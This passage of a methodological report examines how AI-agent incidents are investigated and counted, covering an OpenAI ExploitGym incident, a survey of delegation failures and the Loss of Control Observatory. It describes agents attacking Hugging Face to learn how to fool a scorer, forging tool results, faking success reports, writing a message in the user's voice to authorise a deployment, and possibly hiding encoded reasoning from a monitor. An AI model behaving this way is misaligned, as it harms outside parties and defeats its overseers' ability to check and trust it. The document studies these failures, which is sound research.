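They explain the reasoning behind this as follows. Some of the ExploitGym tasks had been made impossible by mistake. Agents with these tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some began to exchange messages, which OpenAI hadn't meant them to be able to do. Within hours they could produce the correct answer to any task, so they had little need to steal a list of answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had got each answer. They wanted to know how this check worked so that they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700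 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hundreds of agents attacked another company to learn about this check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

The earlier explanation was partly right. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining in the agents' written reasoning. Others joined to find the solution to a particular task, or to get credentials and computing resources that they could share.

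The agents wrote this reasoning before and during the attack, so it is better evidence than the explanation Crane got from his agent afterwards, though it is still not proof. The reasoning also fits the agents' messages to one another and the projects they had worked on for days beforehand. The researchers' private report to OpenAI had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public report to thirty.

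All three faults of context appear in this incident, and even a perfect log of Hugging Face's systems would have recorded none of them. Nobody had told the agents that some tasks were impossible, so that information was missing, though some worked it out. Their belief about the scorer was false. Many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway, so they had that context and did not use it.

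### An investigation by invitation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could read the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI gave them access. The company first invited them for two days. After they questioned how it had put together the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On the last visit, they also learned that a word that kept appearing in the messages was the name of one of the agents, not a stage of the agents' project as they had thought. They would probably have published that error if OpenAI had only given them files once.

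OpenAI set the investigation's period, 26 June to 13 July, and limited its subject to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. The researchers didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it came out and didn't check its claims. They therefore did not independently confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, although the alerts of 27 June and 5 July both fell within the set period.

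OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the scope and terms of the work. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

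Another problem was that the agents had tried to falsify the logs. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt describes these as easily noticed tests, and the researchers saw no case of an agent altering the stored originals. Still, the activity log, which investigators normally use to check what witnesses say, needed checking too. A victim's records are useful for this because an agent that altered its own transcript would also have to alter another company's records to hide the change.

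Outsiders have asked for more. IST wanted to know what instructions OpenAI and others had given the agents in these tests, because a badly worded limit is a different fault from an agent ignoring a clear one. A group of US state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. According to The Decoder, METR, which has its own catalogue of incidents, wants companies to log such events systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the companies' findings.

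### Victims who did not know

Shambaugh had a link to the article about him, and Hugging Face had a security system that detected the intrusion. Other victims get no such warning. The Australian government, for example, learned of access to a Medicare portal only after a delay. Until a victim finds out about the harm, it can't describe it or know to save its logs, and it may delete them on its usual schedule.

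The operator may be the only one who can discover such cases. IST reports that later in July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest of these runs was in April. In one case a model published a malicious software package that ran on fifteen machines owned by people unconnected to the test. IST suggests that Hugging Face may have found its intruder more easily because it is an AI company that uses AI in its defences. It also asks who else the agents in these incidents affected.

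A researcher who advertises for victims won't hear from people who don't know that they are victims. Some will come forward after an operator notifies them, and the researcher also needs to ask them when the notice arrived, what it contained, and which of their records from the time of the incident still existed by then. Their answers would show how much evidence was lost because of the delay, whether or not the operator met any legal deadline (discussed in a later section).

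## Asking users directly: the 2026 delegation-failure survey

Jer Crane, Scott Shambaugh and Hugging Face each chose to publish what had happened to them. A survey can reach people who would never have written anything, because the researcher chooses who answers, and it sets the questions in advance. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 heavy users of agents. They first went through 163,487 Reddit posts to decide what to ask.

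The 2026 survey defines a delegation failure as a case in which an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect. This category is broader than incidents because it includes cases where nobody is harmed, and even cases where the task succeeds. It is also narrower because only the user's expectations count. The agent's attack on Shambaugh was a delegation failure only if the operator had expected the agent to behave differently.

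### From Reddit posts to 23 kinds of failure

The posts date from January 2025 to June 2026 and come from eight Reddit communities, some about particular coding tools and others about agents or language models generally. r/LocalLLaMA and r/ClaudeAI supplied 57% of the posts. The researchers also looked for communities about writing, research and office work, but those were tiny and mostly inactive.

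Three of the researchers first agreed on what to count as a delegation failure. They included posts about agents that went beyond the request, took a serious step without approval or falsely claimed to have finished, for example by saying they had fixed a bug when they hadn't. They left out general complaints, outages and tasks that were simply too hard for the agent, such as a bug it couldn't fix.

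Mittal then read posts from each community until 15 of them described a failure, and the team drafted a first set of categories from those 120 posts. A language model, GPT-5.1, searched samples of up to 16,350 posts for failures that fit none of the categories, and Mittal reviewed every suggestion. This added six categories. The team stopped when another round added none, much like the stopping rule in the critical incident technique.

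The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. The percentages in the table are shares of the 6,623 separate failures the researchers counted on Reddit.

| Group | Share | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Kept running without progress (15.4%); used far more time or money than the task needed (9.1%); stopped too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Broke an explicit instruction (13.0%); departed from the expected steps or agreed plan (11.5%); made a plan the user wouldn't expect (1.8%); kept to a plan that events had overtaken (0.5%) |
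| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Misreported its own actions (10.3%), the state of files or services (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or the contents of a source (0.8%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Did work outside the task (7.5%); took a serious step without asking (4.2%); got round a security control (1.3%); asked when it should have acted (1.2%); acted outside its role (0.8%); gave other agents too much work or access (0.6%) |
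| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounded too certain (3.6%); gave in to the user against the evidence (1.4%); flattered or apologised too much (1.3%); overrated its own work (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealed data to people or tools that should not have had it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passed a check without doing the real task |

One event can belong in several categories. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent took a serious step without asking and probably also broke an explicit instruction, since Crane's rules prohibited guessing.

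The categories describe what the agent did, but most don't identify the cause. For example, "Broke an explicit instruction" covers both cases where the agent had the relevant context but didn't use it and cases where the context was missing. Someone would have to ask the user or read the log to tell which happened.

### How far to trust the Reddit counts

A classifier built on GPT-5.1 read every post, copied out each passage that described a failure and assigned it a category. To check the classifier, two of the researchers labelled 95 posts without seeing its labels, then settled their disagreements. They chose 70 of these posts from those the classifier had already labelled, so that every category appeared at least five times, and picked the other 25 at random.

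Averaged over the categories, 95% of the labels the classifier assigned were right (a precision of 0.95). Its recall, the share of real failures it found, was 0.66, so it missed about a third. The researchers had set it to ignore doubtful cases.

The true recall may well be lower. The classifier found failures in only 4,367 posts, or 2.7% of the total. At that rate, a random sample of 25 would contain fewer than one on average, so the check could barely test how often the classifier missed a failure. A newer model, GPT-5.5, did worse on the same 95 posts, but the comparison was biased against it because GPT-5.1's labels determined which posts were included.

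The researchers' stated aim was to list the kinds of failure that happen, and missed posts hardly matter for that, but they matter more for the ranking. Recall varied from 0.62 to 1.00 between categories, so a category with recall of 1.00 would look 1.6 times as common as an equally common one with recall of 0.62. That difference is enough to reverse the order of the top two categories, running without progress and breaking an instruction.

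The ranking also depends on where people post. Complaints about agents that ran on without progress were most frequent in the two communities for people who run models on their own machines, perhaps because those set-ups are less stable. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) instead examines 547 confirmed safety failures from GitHub pages where users report faults to a program's maintainers. It concludes that the most consequential happened during ordinary tasks, without anyone misusing the agent. People write on those pages to get something fixed, so they probably seldom report problems such as excessive apologising.

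Over the 18 months, the share of adherence failures on Reddit fell from 31% to 21%, while the share of failures to stop or save resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models have become better at following instructions and that users now hand them larger jobs. That's plausible, but because the shares add up to 100%, every other share would rise if complaints about ignored instructions became rarer and nothing else changed.

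### What the 73 users were asked

In July and August 2026 the researchers invited 120 people, chosen at random from 273 who had passed a screening survey, and 73 completed the study for $25 each. The median time was 42 minutes, though the researchers had told people in the invitation that it would take about 30.

Participants first described how they usually worked with agents. They then had to think of a time when they had used one to complete a task, and answer the question "Did anything go wrong or not work as you expected?" This measures unaided recall, meaning what people report when simply asked to remember. (It has nothing to do with the classifier's recall.)

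The rest of the study measured aided recall, meaning what people report after seeing examples. Each participant judged five of the 23 categories. For each, they saw its name, a definition and a story of about 150 words, which GPT-5.1 had written in a user's voice from real Reddit reports. They then answered "Have you experienced this type of failure before?" The options were many times; several times; once or twice; no, but I can imagine it; and no, and I don't think it would happen in my work.

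Those who had experienced the failure were asked:

1. to describe the most recent time, including what they were trying to accomplish, what the agent did and what went wrong
2. how serious the failure was, on a five-point scale
3. how easy it was to notice
4. how likely they were to give agents similar tasks afterwards
5. what they did to recover, and what they changed in the longer term.

The others answered the last four questions about an imagined failure.

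Everyone who finished the survey received the same payment whether or not an agent had ever failed them, so nobody had to invent a failure to qualify. But the invitation described the study as being about how agents fail, which may have attracted people with a grievance. Answering "yes" also led to an extra written question, so a participant in a hurry could have learned this from the first category and answered "no" to the next four.

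### Unaided and aided recall

When simply asked to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific one, and these failures covered 14 of the 23 categories. The other participants gave more general answers. After participants had read the stories, every category had at least one person who reported experiencing it.

The researchers compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when they are opposite and near 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.06 between how often people named a category unaided and how many had experienced it, and 0.03 between the Reddit ranking and the aided one. Mittal and colleagues conclude that neither memory nor Reddit gives a reliable estimate of how common a failure is, and that people need cues to remember the variety of failures they have experienced.

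They are right that silence in answer to an open question doesn't show that nothing happened. But their numbers are weaker evidence of poor memory, because the unaided question asked for only one occasion, and not specifically one when something went wrong. Someone who thought of a task that went well could truthfully answer "no" and still remember a dozen failures.

The coverage of 14 categories is about what people with perfect memories would have produced. Suppose that 36 people each describe one failure, and that the chance p of its belonging to a given category equals that category's share on Reddit. The chance that at least one of them names the category is 1 − (1 − p)^36. Adding this up over all 23 categories gives an expected total of just under 14. (Some answers may have covered two categories, which would raise the expected total a little.)

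The correlations are also imprecise, since each rests on 23 points. By a standard approximation, a measured ρ of −0.06 is compatible with true values from about −0.46 to 0.36, so a moderate correlation could exist. The rankings measure different things, so they could disagree even if nobody forgot anything. The aided figure is the share of people who have ever met a failure. If every user were flattered daily and lost a file once in their life, both failures would score 100%. The unaided ranking shows which failure came to mind, and the Reddit ranking shows which ones people thought were worth posting about.

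So these measures aren't interchangeable. The aided figure also isn't a failure rate, because nobody counted how many tasks the participants had handed to agents.

### The failure that nobody named

The most striking gap concerns what Mittal and colleagues call over-positivity, in which an agent answers criticism with flattery or apology instead of an honest assessment. In one story, a user says a little curtly that a discussion about software design feels unfocused. The agent apologises at length and keeps thanking the user for their patience, but never asks what would help.

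Of the 16 people who judged this category, 13 had experienced it. If the same share held for all 73, about 59 of them would have experienced it, yet none had named it at the start.

Respondents may have failed to mention over-positivity because they forgot it, since it is a habit more than an event and no single occasion stands out. Others may have remembered it but not considered it something that "went wrong", or may have had a worse failure to describe and room for only one. Over-positivity makes up just 1.3% of the Reddit failures. If 36 people each described one failure at that rate, there would be a 62% chance that nobody mentioned it, so its absence isn't surprising.

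The story itself may also have produced some of the 13 "yes" answers. The card presented over-positivity as a type of failure and gave an irritating example, so a participant could then have counted any "Great question!" they had read as a failure. Participants who said "yes" had to describe their own case, which gives some protection against this, but the researchers report no check of whether those descriptions fitted the category. Participants also didn't agree to everything they read. Of the 365 judgements, 187 were "yes", 114 were "no, but I can imagine it", and in 64 the participant rejected the idea that it would happen in their work.

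To tell these explanations apart, the researchers could have followed up by asking the 13 whether they had thought of over-positivity at the start and, if so, why they had left it out. They could also have included an invented failure that no existing agent could commit. The share of people who claimed to have experienced it would have shown roughly how much the format inflated the other figures.

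This gap may not matter much for a study of harm, since an agent's groveling usually doesn't hurt its user. It would be more worrying if people needed a cue to remember small deletions or unexpected charges, and the published figures don't show whether they do.

### Serious failures that are hard to notice

Participants rated bypassing a security control as the most serious failure, at 4.24 out of 5, followed by exposing information, at 4.14. They rated agents misreporting which tools they had as the least serious, at 1.83. Across the categories, participants tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61).

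This result is uncomfortable for anyone who collects accounts, because users can report only what they noticed. In one story, an agent changes the permissions on a protected file so that it can overwrite the file, and the user finds out only by chance. Five of the 17 people who judged that category said they had experienced it, but it may also have happened to some of the other 12 without their knowledge. The researchers found that people more often reported experiencing the kinds of failure that are easier to notice (ρ = 0.46). Fitts and Jones had the same doubt about pilots who reported few instrument-reading errors.

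However, many of the severity ratings come from people who had only imagined the failure. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information had experienced it, so 13 of the ratings behind its severity score of 4.14 are guesses. People who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious than people who had only imagined it, and found it easier to notice. Rare failures would therefore seem more serious and harder to notice even if they were like all the others, because fewer of the people rating them have experienced them. This probably explains only part of the result, since it could shift a category's severity by about half a point, and the categories differ by as much as 2.4 points.

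Mittal and colleagues suggest that experience may make failures seem less alarming. The choice of participants could also produce this pattern, because they were all frequent users. Someone whose agent had lost a business's data in May might no longer be a frequent user in July.

The sample was narrow in other ways too. Of the 73 respondents, 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research, and two thirds were aged 25 to 34. Five of the six researchers who ran the survey worked at Microsoft, which sells the coding agent GitHub Copilot, and the sixth was an intern there. They recruited partly from within their own institution, and employees might not want to describe the worst failure of their employer's product.

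With 14 to 17 people per category, the individual figures are rough even for users of this kind. Over-positivity was reported by 13 of 16 people, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 57% to 93%. Running without progress was reported by 11 of 17, which is compatible with 41% to 83%. The survey can distinguish failures that most of these users have met from failures that few have met, but it can't rank categories with similar shares.

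The paper's last finding is that the failures users met most often tended to have the least developed research (ρ = −0.46), based on a search for surveys, benchmarks, workshops and other signs of an established research field on each category. Running without progress doesn't even have an agreed name, while exposure of information has a benchmark, a workshop and a conference track. The contrast between these two is convincing, but the overall correlation is less certain because it depends on uncertain estimates of how common each failure is.

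### Ratings in place of costs

The researchers did not ask the 73 users how much money or time they had lost, or whether they still had a log. The seriousness scale is a poor substitute. One participant looked through all of an agent's changes, threw them away, redid the job by hand and rated the failure "slightly serious". The researchers noticed this themselves. They had already asked what each person did to recover, so adding "How long did that take?" would have given them a figure in hours.

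People can answer such questions. In the survey behind *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), 55% of 299 respondents had dealt with material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they lost a mean of 1.6 hours a week to it. A separate question asked how much time the respondents' own tool had saved or lost them. Asking only that question would have missed the hours lost by colleagues, much as Crane could not say how long his customers had worked. The 1.6-hour figure depends on the respondents' suspicions being right.

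In the written answers about recovery, the longer-term remedy most often proposed by people who had experienced the failure was changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of their proposals. People who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. The researchers see the experienced users as more pragmatic. They may be, but Crane had also experienced a failure and came to favour limits on access.

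For some purposes, researchers can use logs instead of relying on users' memories. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined the records of 20,574 sessions with coding agents and identified episodes in which a developer objected to something. They coded each episode's form, cause, consequences and resolution. In 90.5% of the episodes, the failure wasted effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. This method counts a failure only if the developer complained during the session. A developer who found a file missing a week later could report it in a survey, but the failure would not be counted in these records.

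### Herb Sutter's poll and repeated counting

In April 2026, Herb Sutter asked readers of his programming blog whether they had seen AI agents do harm (*Poll*, Sutter 2026). He had been hearing from several industries about agents that escaped their sandbox, acted after being told not to, deleted live data, caused outages or wrote very insecure code. He listed these harms above the poll, which aided his readers' recall. He also linked to Crane's post about PocketOS, which was circulating that week.

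The anonymous poll was open to anyone and explicitly welcomed people who had seen no harm. Voters saw the results only after voting, so earlier votes didn't sway them. But Sutter asked for any harm that people had "personally observed or heard about directly from someone who did personally observe it", so the answers could include second-hand accounts.

This wording brings in failures whose operators are too embarrassed, or too tied up in a dispute, to speak for themselves. It also lets one event count many times. If an agent deletes a company's database, the operator and four colleagues see it happen, and each of them tells three friends, then all 20 people can truthfully vote. If another agent wrongly edits a file, and the user fixes it and tells nobody, that event can produce only one vote. With 10 such deletions and 100 such edits, and everyone voting, the poll would show 200 votes for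 deletions and 100 for edits. Deletions would look twice as common as edits when they were really a tenth as common.

PocketOS is the extreme case, because anyone who clicked Sutter's link to Crane's post could then vote, reasonably feeling that they had heard about the deletion directly from a witness.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers and found that 73% were aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. They could have learned of it from personal experience, a colleague or the news, so 73% is not the share who had an incident themselves. Of those who were aware of one, 70% often approved some type of agent action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who reported none. Careless approval might lead to incidents, but the paper points out that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve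 more actions without close review.

Mittal and colleagues mostly avoid hearsay. They told the classifier to judge only what a post's author had experienced or observed, and they asked participants about failures they had experienced themselves. But they don't describe merging posts about the same event, so if two coworkers each posted about the same deletion, their posts would probably count as two failures.

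A pollster who wants to include witnesses can ask voters whether they ran the agent, saw the failure or heard about it, and publish the three totals separately. Asking for the month, the product and what was lost would help match reports of the same event. The pollster can also ask how many people could have reported the event, and divide each vote by that number. The 20 votes for the deletion would then count as one twentieth each and add up to one event. This works for a failure inside a small team, where people can estimate the number, but not for a story that has gone viral.

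### Surveying people whom an agent has harmed

None of these studies recruited people because an agent had harmed them. A survey that did could use the same two stages as Mittal and colleagues, an open question followed by examples. The open question should ask for every failure the person remembers from, say, the past month, followed by "Anything else?" until they have nothing to add. Comparing their answers before and after they see the examples would be a fairer test of memory.

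"Did anything go wrong?" is also too narrow as an opening question. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had students use a general-purpose agent for five tasks. The students generally rated the results as successful but regretted that the agent had acted without their authorisation, most of all in a task involving email. Some were surprised that it had saved a schedule to their files without telling them. Users like these might well answer that nothing went wrong. A second question could ask whether the agent did anything they wish it had checked with them first.

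Asking how many tasks each person had given to agents in the same month would allow a rough estimate of the failure rate, though only for people like those who answered.

Researchers could follow the survey with long interviews, with the log open on the user's screen. They should also invite and pay some people who report no loss, so that nobody gains by inventing one.

Studying rare harms would require a large first stage. If one user in 14 has had an agent expose information, as in the 2026 study, a researcher would have to question about 420 users to find 30 who have had this happen. But because that estimate rests on one case among 14 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 31%, and the researcher might have to question as few as 100 users or as many as 2,400.

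## Collecting posts from X: the Loss of Control Observatory

A screenshot posted within an hour of a failure preserves the exact words of the user's request and the agent's reply, which the user may have forgotten by the time they answer a survey months later. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), of the London think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, collected such posts from X on a large scale for *Scheming in the wild*. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the project, which has since become the Loss of Control Observatory and keeps a running count.

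The researchers were looking for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. An AI system schemes when it pursues something its user or developer doesn't want and hides this. Most of the evidence for such behaviour came from experiments, which critics had called contrived. Posts about ordinary use could show whether AI systems also scheme outside experiments.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

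The collection covers 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and has four stages.

1. Search. A post had to mention AI, and also contain either a word connected with scheming (such as "deceive", "delete" or "without permission") or a sign of alarm (such as "yikes" or a skull emoji). It also needed an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. The search used over 1,000 keywords and returned 3,391,950 posts.
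2. Pre-screening. A cheap language model threw out posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline. This left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls them "transcripts", but many are just posts that might describe an AI system misbehaving.
3. Scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A post scores 3 if the behaviour could easily be an ordinary error. It scores 5 if an ordinary explanation is less plausible than one related to scheming, even if the evidence is partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility in some doubt. A score of 7 requires evidence that would concern a sceptical expert. After the removal of experiments, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
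4. Removing duplicates. Software grouped posts with similar summaries. It then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, provided that their wording was at least slightly similar. A manual check of every group with three or more posts brought the total to 698 incidents.

The study counts a distinct event as an incident if it happened outside an experiment and at least one post about it scored 5 or more. Most incidents (516) scored the minimum of 5, while 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

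People did little of the reading. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reviewed incidents that scored highly or showed a behaviour of particular interest, but they don't report that anyone read all 698. They list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for the "manual review" of duplicates, so it's unclear how much of that review a person did.

To test the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, and the model's agreement with their joint score was 0.77. That is respectable, but 52 posts are far too few to reveal a small error rate that would matter at this scale. If the model gave a 5 to one in every 500 posts that didn't deserve it, it would produce about 365 false reports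 among the 183,420 posts, or two fifths of the 895. A test of 52 posts would probably not include any such error.

The check for duplicates is also flawed. It split one group of five posts about Replit's coding agent into five incidents because the posts spanned 93 days. But according to the paper's description, two of the posts are about the deletion of a live database during a code freeze, two are about a wiped codebase, and the fifth is a round-up of failures by several agents. The database deletion is almost certainly Jason Lemkin's from July 2025, three months before the collection began. A handful of such errors hardly changes the total, but they show that the Observatory records when incidents were posted about rather than when they happened.

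The software might also have merged reports of separate incidents, such as two strangers losing files to Claude in the same month, and nobody checked groups of two. Such mistakes may have been more common in the later months, when there were more reports, which would make the rise look smaller than it was.

### What three of the posts show

One user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, asked the agent to "clear the cache". The agent ran a deletion command on the whole D: drive instead of the project's folder, without asking for confirmation. The user lost years of photographs and client work, possibly for good. The task and most of the harm are clear, but it's unclear what context the agent was missing, if any. It may never have had the right folder's path, or it may have had the path and written the command badly.

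Another user's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, reported that it had saved some files to disk when it had only kept them in its context. The user asked twice for verification, and both times the agent confirmed that the files were there. The data was lost when the software compacted the session. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list this as strategic deception. A log might instead show an ordinary error, such as a save command that failed but returned a success message, in which case the agent had false information in its context.

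In the third case, Claude was about to deploy a website when it wrote a message in the user's voice: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy". It had no permission from the user, but it treated this message as permission and put the site live, deleting files in the process. When the user objected, Claude attributed the message to the user. A screenshot can't fully rule out that the user wrote the message and forgot, but the activity log probably could, because it records where each message came from.

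The scoring form has no field for what the user asked, what the agent didn't know, or the hours or money lost to the failure. It does include a level of harm, and the paper describes most harms as limited, minor or easy to recover from. One of the few sums of money given is about $270,000 in crypto tokens, which an agent sent to someone who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. But the recipient had manipulated the agent, so this failure involved an adversary.

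The rules also work against people harmed by a stranger's agent, because the model must give a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, and these people don't have one.

### Testing the 4.9-fold rise

The Observatory identified 65 incidents from the first 32 days and 319 from the last 32 days, 4.9 times as many. To check whether people were simply posting more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared this increase with two measures of posting on X. Posts that passed pre-screening rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Incidents rose from 0.2% to 0.6% of the posts that passed pre-screening.

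More posting therefore can't explain the whole rise, but a regression in the paper's appendix suggests that it explains a good part. Daily incidents grew exponentially at a rate of 0.013 a day, or 0.008 a day after adjusting for both measures of posting. Over the 120 days between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, the unadjusted rate gives a 4.8-fold rise (e^(0.013 × 120)) and the adjusted rate gives a 2.6-fold rise (e^(0.008 × 120)).

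The remaining growth could still come from more use of agents. The number of pre-screened posts measures how much people talk about AI misbehaving in general, including chatbots as well as agents. Suppose 10,000 people on X ran coding agents in October and 50,000 did in March, and each month 0.65% of them posted a failure that scored at least 5. The count would rise from 65 to 325 without the agents getting any worse. If millions of chatbot users kept complaining at their usual rate, the total number of pre-screened posts would barely change. Growth on this scale is plausible, since OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during those five months.

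It could also come from better evidence. A complaint that an agent "went rogue" fails the threshold on its own but may pass with a picture of the terminal. As users see screenshots of failures attracting attention, more of them will probably attach one. In the last weeks of the study, 112 posts were about an OpenClaw agent that deleted emails from a Meta director's inbox. Removing duplicates reduces those posts to one incident, but it can't remove posts from users who were prompted by the story to report their own agents' failures.

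Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the rise could reflect more capable models, wider use, different reporting habits or a change in the models' tendency to misbehave, and that their method can't reliably track that tendency over time. They also lack a denominator for calculating a rate.

They could narrow down the possible explanations with data they already have. The scoring model records which AI model a post mentions. If incidents involving a model kept rising for weeks after its release, and its developer had not changed it, more use or more sharing would be the more likely cause, though the software around the model might have changed. They could also publish the monthly number of posts that scored from 2 to 4. If better screenshots were raising the scores of weak reports above the threshold, the number of weak reports should have grown more slowly than the number of incidents.

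### The dispute over "scheming"

Under the paper's definition, scheming requires both misalignment and covertness. The count of 698 is much broader because it includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only misaligned or only covert. Under the scoring instructions, a single action counts as misaligned if it departs from what the user wanted, such as deleting valuable data or disobeying explicit instructions. The model was also supposed to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, but it didn't always do so. For example, Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the Antigravity agent "misinterpreted" the request to clear the cache, but the count still includes the resulting deletion.

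The Observatory classifies even its highest-scoring incident as strategic misalignment, not scheming. In that incident, an OpenClaw agent published an article about Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer. Strategic misalignment doesn't require covertness, and the agent posted the article openly. The Observatory also describes the incident as contrary to the operator's intentions, but the main evidence for this is the anonymous operator's own word.

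Some AI safety researchers use "scheming" much more narrowly, to mean that a model pretends to behave well during training so that it can gain power later. The paper reports no such case and explains that posts about ordinary use would be very unlikely to reveal one.

The label became broader still when the press reported the counts. A chart in the paper calls the 698 events "misalignment incidents", and the Observatory now calls such events loss of control incidents. The paper's introduction describes an AI system as outside human control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and nothing in the collection comes close to that. The Romanian report *Creștere puternică a incidentelor în care inteligența artificială scapă*, from Știrile ProTV, keeps related behaviour in its definition. The Croatian report *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu*, from Dalmacija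 Danas, defines an incident as clear signs of deceptive or manipulative behaviour. A reader of the Croatian report would assume that every incident involved deception, but a wrong deletion can be enough to count as an incident.

Critics had raised the question of intent before anyone collected these posts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite *Lessons from a chimp*, in which Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming to the search for language in apes. Summerfield and colleagues argue that such research has tended to gather anecdotes instead of testing hypotheses, and that coaxing a model into a behaviour doesn't show that it is inclined to behave that way. Posts from ordinary use partly answer the objection about coaxing, but not the one about anecdotes, because a screenshot that someone found striking enough to post is still an anecdote.

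A screenshot can show that an agent ran a deletion command after its user had typed "stop", but not whether the agent was determined to finish, had misread the message or had not yet received it. In four of the paper's eight examples of strategic deception, the summary cites what the AI system later said about its own behaviour. One agent had repeatedly claimed to have fixed a bug, and later explained that it had invented results "so you'd stop being angry". The user could establish without the confession that the bug was still there, but the confession is the only evidence of the motive, and it is as weak as the one Jer Crane obtained at PocketOS.

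Some other posts include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend treating incidents that depend on this reasoning more cautiously than those where the behaviour itself is visible.

They concede that it is hard to establish scheming in any single incident, and that errors of understanding could explain the most serious harms they found. They argue that the incidents are still worth tracking, as aviation tracks near misses, because an agent that ignores instructions or lies to its user today could do so with higher stakes later. They also expect innocent explanations to become less plausible as models improve. In August, according to Știrile ProTV, Tommy Shaffer Shane said that people sometimes believe such behaviour occurs only in tests, but that the Observatory sees similar behaviour in wider use.

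The comparison with aviation is a good reason to keep collecting reports, but it weakens the case for using the word. A pilot can report descending to the wrong altitude without anyone having to decide what he intended. A record that says "The agent deleted files after its user told it to stop" would be just as useful, and a sceptic could accept it. The argument about improving models is also weaker than it looks, because people give more capable agents longer and more complicated jobs, which leave more room for honest mistakes.

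### Forged and trimmed transcripts

More than nine in ten of the incidents are supported by only one post, judging by the group sizes that Shaffer Shane and colleagues publish. If that post is false, the collection usually contains nothing else to contradict it.

The transcripts in the posts are either share links or screenshots. A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's website, and the paper describes such links as impossible to fake. A link proves that the product generated the text, but it may not show standing instructions that the user set beforehand, and a user can ask a chatbot to play a villain. Screenshots are easier to forge, since anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser before taking one. However, they are the only option for most agents, which work in a terminal or on a user's machine and have no share link.

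The defence against forgery is the scoring model, which is instructed to reject jokes, advertising and implausible claims. This should remove a lot of rubbish, but it won't stop a careful forger, who will make the transcript plausible. The model also didn't always apply its rules. It should have given a score of 0 to an incident in which an agent published malicious packages to a public software library, because the evidence was an email exchange with no transcript. The authors noticed this and kept the incident because the emails appeared authentic to them.

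Cropping is probably a more common problem than forgery, and it need not be dishonest. A user may capture only the part of the conversation that shocked them and leave out the instruction that led to it. For example, a screenshot might show an agent deleting a folder and then apologising. If an earlier message read "remove anything you don't need", the failure was partly due to a vague request. The rubric allows a score of 5 on partial evidence, so cropped conversations can enter the count by design.

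The paper's example of a new behaviour has this weakness. Anthropic uses a second model to summarise Claude's reasoning for users. In a screenshot from X, the second model refuses to summarise the reasoning because it contains hidden, encoded text. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that Claude may have tried to deceive the second model, but add that they can't verify the transcript. The screenshot doesn't include the user's prompt. If the user had put encoded text in the prompt, perhaps to see what would happen, the encoded reasoning might just be a response to it.

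A person who posted a screenshot may still have the whole session. The paper mentions contacting posters as a possible further check. It also compares its data with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report reactions to medicines without proof of the cause. The Observatory could pick 100 incidents at random, ask each poster for the full record, and ask about anything the screenshot leaves unclear. If five turned out to be forged, the share of forgeries among all the incidents would probably be between 2% and 11%. Many posters wouldn't answer, and forgers would be the least likely to.

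### The counts since March

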